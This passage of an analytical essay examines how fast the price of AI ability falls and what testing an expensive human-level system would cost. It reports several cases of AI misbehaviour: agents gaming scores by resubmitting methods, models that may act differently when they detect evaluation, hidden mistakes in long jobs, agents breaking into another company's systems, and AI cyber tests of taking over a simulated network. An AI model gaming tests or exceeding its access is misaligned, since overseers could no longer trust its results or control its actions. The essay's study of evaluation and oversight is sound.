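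The same calculation shows how much earlier a developer could have human-level AI by paying more. If costs fall tenfold a year and human-level AI will cost the same as a human worker's wage in 2031, a developer willing to pay ten times that wage could have it in 2030. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the two trends behind this. Reasoning models do better the more people spend on running them, and any given level of performance soon becomes cheaper. So an expensive first system need not delay the cheap one, and could just be available before it.

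### How fast the price of a fixed ability has fallen

In its reply to Ord in February 2026, Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting reached a similar score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the bill fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

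The institute gave reasons to expect prices to fall less in future. Below some size, a model probably can't work well as an agent, however its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the price of a given benchmark score may have fallen further than the price of real work.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reached the same range with more data. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token on offer at the time, using archived price pages from April 2024 to November 2025. For a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming, the price fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included the other models, the fall was almost half as large.

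They also found that the price of running the best available models rose 3 to 18 times a year. For example, if the best answer costs $1 this year, an equally good one might cost 10 to 20 cents next year, while the new best answer costs $3 to $18. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. This supports Ord's premise that developers reach new abilities partly by spending more on each task, but the falling prices show how quickly the same abilities become affordable.

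The newest estimate is higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise an Epoch AI report that tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by a factor of 13 a year on average. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

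Prices fell fastest when a level of performance was new, by a factor of about 75 a year, and slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. A human-level system would also be new, so the early rate may matter most. If the fall slowed steadily from the first rate to the second, a system that started at ten times the human wage would cost the same as the wage in about seven months, and one that started at a hundred times the wage would take about 16 months.

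Other data also fit a very fast early fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of scoring in the highest band on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band. For programming, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a rate equivalent to about a 64-fold fall in a year.

### Prices, costs and the work around the model

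Some of the early fall may come from shrinking profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article about the full report, notes that the study did not test this explanation and that the fast early fall appears in only three of the five benchmarks. One reader of Roodman and Bye's post said that prices are also distorted because investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss.

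The premium a developer charges for a human-level system can disappear in the week a rival launches its own model. But if the system is expensive because an hour of its work ties up a hundred chips, it gets cheaper only when developers find a way to use fewer chips or when chips become cheaper.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the part of the price fall that came from technical progress. They used the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can host, so competition leaves little room for a markup. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they were left with a fall of about threefold a year from better algorithms. If chips also improve by 27% a year, the rate Newman assumed, running costs fall about 3.8-fold a year. A system that cost ten times the human wage would then match it in about 21 months. For a system that really is expensive to run, the 3.8-fold rate seems a safer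 guide than the 75-fold rate, though a wasteful first version might get cheaper much faster for a few months.

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's post expected the full cost of finished work, including retries and human checks, to fall much more slowly than the price of the model's own work. Suppose a system costs $720 for each hour of work and a person's check adds $40. If the system's cost falls 13-fold in a year, the total drops from $760 to about $95. Another 13-fold fall would only bring the total to about $44, because the person's check still costs $40.

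### Why price per token and price per task can part

Prices per token are the easiest to track because companies publish them, but the price per task can move in the opposite direction. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token rose nearly threefold while the cost of reaching the score fell by two-thirds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came with a 75% cut in one of its token charges, but its cost per task on a broad set of tests rose to $3.69, from $3.14 for Fable 5.

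Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured token prices with the kind of index statisticians use for computers. The index uses 21,024 posted prices and a scale that combines many benchmark scores to estimate the price of a model of constant ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). At 40% a year, the cost of an AI would fall from ten times a human's wage to the same as the wage in four and a half years.

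Zhu's data did not show that the price per task fell at constant quality, but they were too limited to test the 13-fold estimate. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to earlier months. The per-task figures also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest at their level in Epoch AI's data.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall | Time from ten times the wage to parity |
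|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Price per token, models of all levels | 1.7-fold | 54 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Better algorithms alone | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Roodman and Bye | The same, for newly reached scores | 75-fold | 6 months |

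The lowest price for reaching a given score is the better guide to when parity becomes possible, because one affordable system is enough. Zhu's index better reflects the whole market, where many customers stay with a more expensive model. Neither method has tracked prices for anything like a human-level system, and the price of work that takes days and has no answer key could change differently from the price of answering a test question.

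Zhu found that the price of each existing model fell only 7% a year. The rest of the fall came from new models, and half of it happened in two months, February and September 2025. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. So the first human-level system might keep its price for most of a year, until a successor is released at a tenth of the price. A government that planned for a smooth decline could be unprepared for such a sudden drop.

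### How developers make the same ability cheaper

Distillation most directly reduces the repeated attempts that make such a system expensive. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at a programming problem and runs tests to find the one that works. Its developer can train a smaller model on the successful attempts from millions of such problems, producing a model that often succeeds on its first try. The developer pays for the failed attempts once, during this process, so later users don't have to.

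Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Developers still seem to have plenty of room to reduce token use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the number of tokens agents used on programming tasks varied widely from run to run, and that runs with more tokens were no more likely to succeed. Agents also feed the same material back into the model repeatedly, which accounts for much of the cost.

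Better serving software lowers the cost of each token without changing the model's abilities. In *speculative decoding*, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Other methods shrink or rearrange the working memory for each conversation, so the same chip can handle more conversations at once. Newer chips also reduce the cost of each operation.

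These savings multiply. If a successor needs a quarter of the tokens, runs on a model a third of the size, and uses software and chips that together are 1.5 times as efficient, it costs one-eighteenth as much. The savings would arrive at different times. Engineers can install new serving software within weeks, while distillation takes another training run and new chips depend on the manufacturer's schedule.

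### A cheap system with no expensive stage in public

Repeating the distillation step could make the public part of the window disappear. In his essay for Forethought, Ord explains the idea through AlphaGo Zero, the program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Its training worked like this:

1. A neural network looks at the board, rates the possible moves and estimates the chance of winning.
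2. A search program calls the network thousands of times to explore moves and replies. The two together play better than the network alone, but each move takes far more computing. This step is *amplification*.
3. DeepMind trains the network to predict the moves that the search preferred, and who won the game. This step is distillation, and it moves some of the search's skill into the network.
4. The better network guides a new search, and the process repeats.

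Within 36 hours, the program with search was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, it had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network evaluated each position only once and was rated at 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

Go therefore had something like a gap between an expensive system and a cheap one, though it fell entirely within one company's training run. A version that was expensive to run could beat the best people by the second day, and a version that was cheap to run had reached professional level by day 40 at the latest.

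A developer might do the same with a language model. It would let the model reason at great length, train a new model to give the same final answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process with the new model. The expensive human-level versions would be used only to train other models. The first human-level model that customers or officials saw could already cost less than a person, even if Ord was right that human-level ability would first appear at a very high price.

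Ord is not sure this would work for language models. Progress might level off quickly, each round might need a larger model or take too long, and engineers might need years to remove the obstacles. Go also has a clear winner at the end of each game, while most work has no such clear result. Mathematics and programming come close, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, but there is no comparable test for a negotiation strategy or a diagnosis that doctors dispute.

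The Elo ratings point to another limit. A 400-point advantage means the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one, and search still added more than 2,100 points to the rating. So DeepMind had to make the amplified program far better than any person before the network alone could match a professional. If distillation loses as much in language models, a developer could have an expensive system well beyond human level before it had a cheap one at human level. There would still be time before the price of human-level AI fell, but the expensive system would be more dangerous than the one Ord had in mind.

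### How soon a cheaper near-equal appears

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to 9to5Mac and Reuters. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports the company's claim that Opus 5.5 performs like Fable 5.1 on much of its work, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged more for the previous Opus model. In tests reported by Tom's Hardware, that earlier model had cost about a third less per task than the Fable models.

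If the claim is right, a much cheaper model that was nearly as capable came out three weeks later. That is too short a time to develop such a model from scratch, so Anthropic must have been working on both at once. The interval reflects its release schedule more than how fast it can cut costs. It still suggests that a company could be well into developing the cheaper successor when it first shows the expensive model.

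A low price alone is weak evidence that the same work has become cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as its GPT-6 Astra, but that does not establish that Sol can do Astra's work. Prices differ even more between companies. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a run on a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two did not necessarily do equally good work, but if a later GLM model matched Astra at that price, the cost of Astra's level of work would fall about 150-fold in one release.

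A cheaper model that is "near-equal" to the best can still lack an important ability. Tom's Hardware reported that mid-priced models offered 90% of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost. When the first human-level system arrives, the 10% that cheaper models lack might be the ability to finish a job without a person's help.

Open-weight models give another measure of how fast an ability spreads, and one that no single company controls. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that leading performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Gundlach and colleagues similarly estimate that open models generally lag by a few months to a year. They found that open models were already the cheapest choice at low and middling scores, while closed models had the top scores.

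At that pace, a developer that kept its human-level system expensive would have about a year before outsiders could run a model that scored as well on benchmarks. The lag may be longer in real work, for the reasons Epoch AI gave about distilled models. An open model would widen use only if it needed much less computing power than the original.

### What could build up before the price falls

A *deployment overhang* is a buildup of demand, chips and uses while a system is too expensive to use widely, so that use jumps when its price falls. In a hardware overhang, by contrast, enough chips to run very many copies already exist when the software for human-level AI arrives.

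Much of the build-up would be unplanned. A law firm could try the system on a few cases, work out which tasks it does well, write the software to connect it to the firm's files, and then wait for the price to drop. Others may hold off just because they expect a better deal. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why a customer would commit to a service now if a cheaper and more capable one is weeks or months away. Meanwhile, companies would keep installing chips for the models they already sell.

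OpenAI's 2025 chips could run 70,000 copies if each task needed a hundred times as many tokens as GPT-5 used. Suppose each copy initially costs $1,000 an hour, the cost falls tenfold a year, and the developer triples its stock of chips each year. The number of copies it can run then depends on why the cost falls. If the whole fall comes from each copy using less computing, each chip can run ten times as many copies after a year. If computing per copy falls only threefold, as in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for algorithms, and the rest comes from cheaper chips and lower margins, each chip can run three times as many.

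| Time since the first system | Hourly cost | Possible copies if computing per copy falls 10-fold a year | Possible copies if it falls 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 year | $100 | 2.1 million | 630,000 |
| 2 years | $10 | 63 million | 5.7 million |

For comparison, 63 million copies would equal nearly half of the full-time workforce of the United States.

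The number of copies in use could rise more abruptly than the number that could be run. In the eleventh month the system still costs about $120 an hour, so an employer who pays people $100 an hour has no reason to use it. A month later it costs the same as a person, and soon after that it costs less. Use could then climb from tens of thousands of copies to hundreds of thousands or more within a few months, as the developer moved chips from its other models.

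It could also rent chips from elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. In principle, they could expand their computing three- to fivefold without anyone making another chip, though they would have to outbid the current users.

Some evidence suggests that customers respond quickly to lower prices. Tom's Hardware reported that token use had grown more than 25-fold in a year as capable models became cheaper, and had doubled in the latest month. Some of that growth will have come from longer reasoning on the same tasks, so useful work probably rose by less.

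### What would make the jump smaller

The system would become cheaper than human workers at different times in different jobs. In the example, it becomes cheaper than a lawyer on $300 an hour after about six months, and cheaper than a bookkeeper on $30 an hour after about 18. The gap between the two would be about seven months if costs fell 50-fold a year, and about 17 months if they fell fivefold. A very fast fall would therefore shorten the window, and the system would undercut workers in more occupations at around the same time.

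Early buyers would make the rise in use still more gradual. A factory owner with a stopped production line would pay $1,000 an hour for the system, and so would some AI companies, so there would already be some use before the price fell. Offices that had already given an AI the easier nine-tenths of a job would change less when the last tenth became affordable.

The supply of chips would be the firmest limit on use. At parity in the example, at most 2.1 million copies could run, and employers would probably want far more. Their bidding would hold the price close to the wages of the best-paid people the system could replace, even as the developer's costs kept falling. Use would then grow only as fast as new chips and better software allowed, doubling about every two and a half months or every four months in the table's two cases. That would be extraordinarily fast for an economy, but it would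 not put tens of millions of copies to work in the first week.

The developer would also need some of the chips to train its next model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* suggests that labs might plausibly use about 60% of their computing to serve customers. If so, even stopping all training would raise the number of copies by only about two-thirds. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that computing will keep growing through the decade but lists shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons it might not. Such shortages could keep the chip stock from tripling each year, and both columns of the table would then grow more slowly.

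Firms also take time to change how they work. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the benefit of cheap AI depends on institutions, infrastructure and people's skills, which don't improve 13-fold a year. A hospital might need a year to test a cheap system, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, but it could do much of that with a few copies while the system was still expensive. Organisations that had prepared this way could switch as soon as they could get the chips, so slow adoption would soften the jump in use mainly among those that hadn't.

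## What can be learned from a model that is costly to run

A developer could let researchers study an expensive human-level system long before ordinary firms could afford to use it. The researchers could more easily answer questions that take few runs. Ten runs are enough to show that a system can do something, but showing that it almost never does something takes thousands. At $1,000 a run, the first test would cost $10,000 and the second several million dollars.

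### What a test costs

The price of a test is easy to work out:

cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

Testers run each task several times because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a test has 500 questions, the model answers each one five times, and each answer takes 10,000 tokens. The test would use 25 million tokens, which would cost $1,250 at the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for Astra's output. If a system needed a hundred times as many tokens, the same test would cost $125,000.

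The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview a much longer task in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. It had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion tokens in total. At Astra's list prices, a 100-million-token attempt would cost about $100 if the model mostly reread stored text, or $5,000 if it newly wrote every token, so ten would cost between $1,000 and $50,000.

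Longer runs leave less money for repeats. AISI gave three older models 15 attempts each with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, but only five each when the limit was 100 million.

A tight budget can also hide what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. Drew Breunig concluded from this that defenders need to spend more tokens finding weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them (reported in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). Similarly, evaluators who spend $5,000 on an attempt may underestimate what a criminal group willing to spend $50,000 could do with the model.

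### How little ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts. AISI had never seen a model do this, and even one success would have been enough to show that it was possible. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

A month later AISI tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier version (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). This difference is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes in ten about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence because no model had solved it before.

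AISI would need about 80 attempts at a task to measure a success rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points. At Astra's list prices, those attempts would cost between $8,000 and $400,000.

Testers can learn more from each expensive run by scoring partial progress. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a complete takeover, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps shows the difference between the two models more clearly than counting complete takeovers, and it costs nothing extra. Step counts are less useful for a failure such as deceiving a user, which may have no earlier steps to count.

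### Showing that a failure is rare

Safety researchers often want to show that a system almost never does something harmful. If it fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher at 95% confidence, researchers need enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

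To support the claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 runs, researchers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Cost at $1 a run | Cost at $1,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | $30 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | $3 million |
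| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | $30 million |

Some failures may appear only in long jobs, for example when a system has worked on a project for days and could cheat to get past an obstacle. At the illustrative $720 an hour, a job that would take a person a 40-hour week costs $28,800. Running 3,000 such jobs would cost about $86 million, a large sum even for a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing the system.

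Thorough testing costs most in the early period, when caution is most useful. Waiting would make the tests cheaper, but it would also make the system cheaper for everyone else. If costs fell tenfold in a year, the 3,000 jobs would cost $8.6 million, but the system would cost $72 an hour, less than an engineer, and its price would no longer limit its use for engineering work.

Researchers can spend less by testing for failures in the situations where they are most likely. If a system cheats once in a thousand ordinary jobs but once in ten when the only honest solution is very slow, about 30 runs of the slow jobs would probably reveal the problem. Researchers can also save a long job partway through and rerun only the last two hours, for $1,440 instead of $28,800. Both methods are good for finding failures, but they don't measure how often failures would happen in ordinary use, because the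 researchers have chosen the situations.

The 3/*p* rule also assumes that testers can recognise a failure and that the system behaves the same in tests as in use. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, doubts the second assumption. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated as one of three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough. A system that recognised tests could behave perfectly in all 3,000 runs and still fail in use.

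### Too few long tasks

Money for running a model would not help without suitable tasks to test it on. For its estimates of time horizons, AISI had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had timed only a few people on them. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in a METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

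Testing an AI on long tasks is expensive partly because people have to be timed doing them first. Suppose a tester wants 50 tasks of 40 hours each and pays three engineers $120 an hour each to do every task. That would cost $720,000. Ten 40-hour attempts at each task by an AI that costs $720 an hour to run would add $14.4 million.

The testers could do the first part of this work years before a human-level system exists, since the engineers' time would cost the same then. If they waited for the system to arrive, much of the window might pass before they had tests difficult enough for it.

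When AISI estimates time horizons, it also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models easier to compare. It calls this limit relatively low and notes that recent models benefit most from a higher one. Such a limit would make an expensive human-level system seem weaker than it is.

### Learning from work the system has already done

Researchers don't always need new runs, because a system in paid use, or at work on its developer's own research, leaves records of work that someone else has already paid for. If only 700 copies worked day and night at a person's pace, they would finish 3,000 forty-hour jobs in about a week. Running those jobs as a test would cost $86 million, while getting them as records of ordinary work would cost nothing extra.

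Examining records of use is probably the best way to look for rare failures in an expensive system. This requires access to the records, and customers' work is often confidential. Records of the developer's own use are easier to share, but they would mostly cover programming and AI research.

Somebody also has to read the model's output. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, complained that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong and overconfident. Agents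 that make few enough mistakes to write a tolerable summary could still easily miss a failure that happens once in 3,000 jobs.

### Research on the inside of the model

Running costs matter less in *interpretability*, the study of the calculations inside a model. Inference scaling doesn't make each token more expensive. A researcher who wanted to see how the model represents a false statement could run it on a million tokens of short examples. At Astra's output price, that would cost $50, however many tokens the model needed for a full day's work. The experiment would cost more if the system were expensive because it had far more parameters.

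Such work requires access to the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the experiments, because customers see only text. A model that reaches human level by reasoning at great length may be quite ordinary in its first thousand tokens, so researchers who looked only at short examples would be studying a weaker system. They could avoid this problem by recording one long run and examining a few thousand moments from it.

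Researchers can reasonably use an expensive system to study how a model works and what it is capable of, but it is poorly suited to measuring how often something happens. They also cannot learn from a few copies how large numbers of copies would behave together.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Bostrom expected part of the burst in safety progress to come from the AI's own work. AI systems have already cheaply done some alignment research (research on making AI behave as its developers intend).

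Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak model and a properly trained strong model. Two people scored 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. They cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing used to train models.

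Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. For each problem:

1. Four AI agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed ways to train a small model out of the bad behaviour.
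3. Each method trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on several tests and rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities.
5. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

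The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had no chance to test and improve their ideas, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 noisy results. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, compared with up to $5,100 for the roughly four people who worked on each problem. These figures exclude the chips used for training. If the agents cost forty times as much to run, they would no longer be cheaper than the researchers. If they cost a hundred times as much, running five of them would cost about $13,000 for 6.4 hours, and $96,000 instead of $960 for the full 48 hours.

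A developer could still afford that, but it might not need the expensive system to do the research. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's score to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. The scores cover only the ten problems, so they don't mean that Sonnet could replace the company's alignment work, but they suggest that cheap agents could do useful research on a more expensive model.

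Checking each solution would then be the expensive part. If every check took 100 runs at $1,000 each, trying 50 solutions would cost $5 million. Anthropic concluded from its earlier experiment that designing evaluations was replacing proposing and carrying out ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. An expensive model would make that bottleneck worse, because every evaluation would have to run on it.

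Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow for a similar reason. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. Testing for failures that appear only after days of work would require long runs, and the agents would have no test to improve on for failures that nobody has noticed yet.

Automated research may also look successful when it isn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment work consists of vague tasks that are hard for people to check. Even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could then produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, and the developer would release the next system with false confidence. This is much less of a worry for the ten problems that Chen and colleagues chose, since those already had good tests, but a human-level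 system would probably raise many questions that lack such tests.

### Whether the findings would apply to the cheaper model

Most people would use only a cheaper successor, perhaps a distilled one, so research on the expensive system would help only if the two behaved similarly.

Distillation copies behaviour, so a habit in the expensive model's answers will tend to show up in the cheaper model's. Traits that can't be seen in the answers can pass between models too. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, though nothing in the numbers referred to owls. A tendency to give harmful answers spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the lists. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

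That exception matters because a cheaper successor would often be a smaller model with a different base. Its developer might then have less reason to fear hidden traits, but the successor would still pick up anything visible in the training answers through ordinary imitation. If the successor had the same base and was cheaper only because it reasoned more briefly, it could pick up both hidden and visible traits.

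The cheaper model could also have faults of its own. Epoch AI found heavily distilled models more brittle than their benchmark scores suggested, so a successor might mishandle unusual requests that the original could handle. Safety methods might not carry over either. For example, researchers might find that they could catch the expensive system planning to deceive someone by reading its intermediate reasoning, but this method would fail on a successor trained to give the same answers without that reasoning.

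The results on the ten problems are somewhat encouraging, because training methods that worked on small models also worked on larger ones. But a developer making a cheaper successor would go from a larger model to a smaller one, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether one model's faults predicted another's.

Researchers can deal with much of this uncertainty by testing the successor directly. At $1 a run, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 costs only $3,000. The expensive system would mainly help them decide what to test for. If it had tried to hide a mistake in 4 of 50 long jobs, they could build a test for that behaviour and run it thousands of times on the cheaper model. They would need to work quickly, though, as Anthropic released a cheaper model that nearly matched Claude Fable 5.1 after three weeks.

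### Paying for outside tests

The cost would affect outside researchers most, because they have less money than the developer and normally pay the list price. The developer pays only what its chips cost to run. Developers could partly solve this by giving evaluators free or discounted access.

They could also reserve some of their computing for outside research, because money alone would not help if every copy were busy. A developer that could run 70,000 copies and set aside 1% of them would have 700 for outside research, enough to finish 3,000 forty-hour jobs in about a week. If it could run only 700 copies in total, the same share would be seven, and the jobs would take almost two years. When copies are that scarce, evaluators would need a much larger share or access to the records of everyone else's work.

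Existing arrangements deal more with access than with computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company in this way are called *embedded evaluators*. Apollo Research had argued for such access partly because the most serious dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. An expensive human-level system might be in internal use for most of the window.

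Anthropic was the first to grant this access, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data or the model's architecture. Without customer data, they cannot read most records of paid work, and not knowing the architecture could hinder research on the model's internals.

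OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The table compares the terms for Apollo Research and Transluce with those for METR at Anthropic.

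| Evaluator | Company | What it can study | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk assessors can see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour, for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and what employees say needs its confirmation or independent proof |
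| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models, transcripts and internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

The last restriction in the table could matter a great deal, because a human-level system that was too expensive to sell would be an internal-only model, and Transluce could not publish any of its findings about the model. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they could still lead the company to act. But Ord's argument requires ministers or the public to see what the system can do, and unpublished findings would not show them.

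Many researchers thought OpenAI had fallen short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such assessments yet and that it expected to make the assessments deeper over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

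Even wide access doesn't ensure that outsiders learn much. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A report on a new human-level system would contain even more information that competitors could use, so readers might have to take the evaluators' word for the most important findings.

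The agreements offer less on computing. OpenAI will pay for the computing that Transluce uses, and it has promised Apollo Research what it needs for independent tests. Transluce's published terms set no minimum amount, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. These arrangements may be enough for current models. But if a system cost $720 an hour, an evaluator who needed 3,000 long runs would need $86 million of computing, and a general promise to cover costs might not extend to that amount. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources.

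Setting up access for outside evaluators also takes time. Altman made his promise on 12 September, OpenAI announced its agreements nine weeks later, and Transluce's staff were due to start in early December. If a system at first cost ten times the human wage and its price fell at the fastest rates that Roodman and Bye measured, its price would match the wage in about seven months. A developer that began negotiating only once it had such a system could use up more than a third of that time before an outside evaluator ran the first test.

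## Whether developers would spend the time on safety or on cutting costs

Outside evaluators can study an expensive human-level system only if its developer gives them copies to test and staff to answer their questions. The developer could use the same copies and staff to make the system cheaper, and would have strong financial reasons to do so.

Suppose again that a developer rents out 10,000 copies at $1,000 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, and each costs $720 an hour to run. The developer would earn $5.6 billion a year after running costs. Halving the running cost would add $7.2 billion a year from the same customers. If the developer cut the cost to $72 an hour, it could charge $90 and undercut human engineers who cost $120 an hour. A million copies working the same hours would then earn $36 billion a year after running costs.

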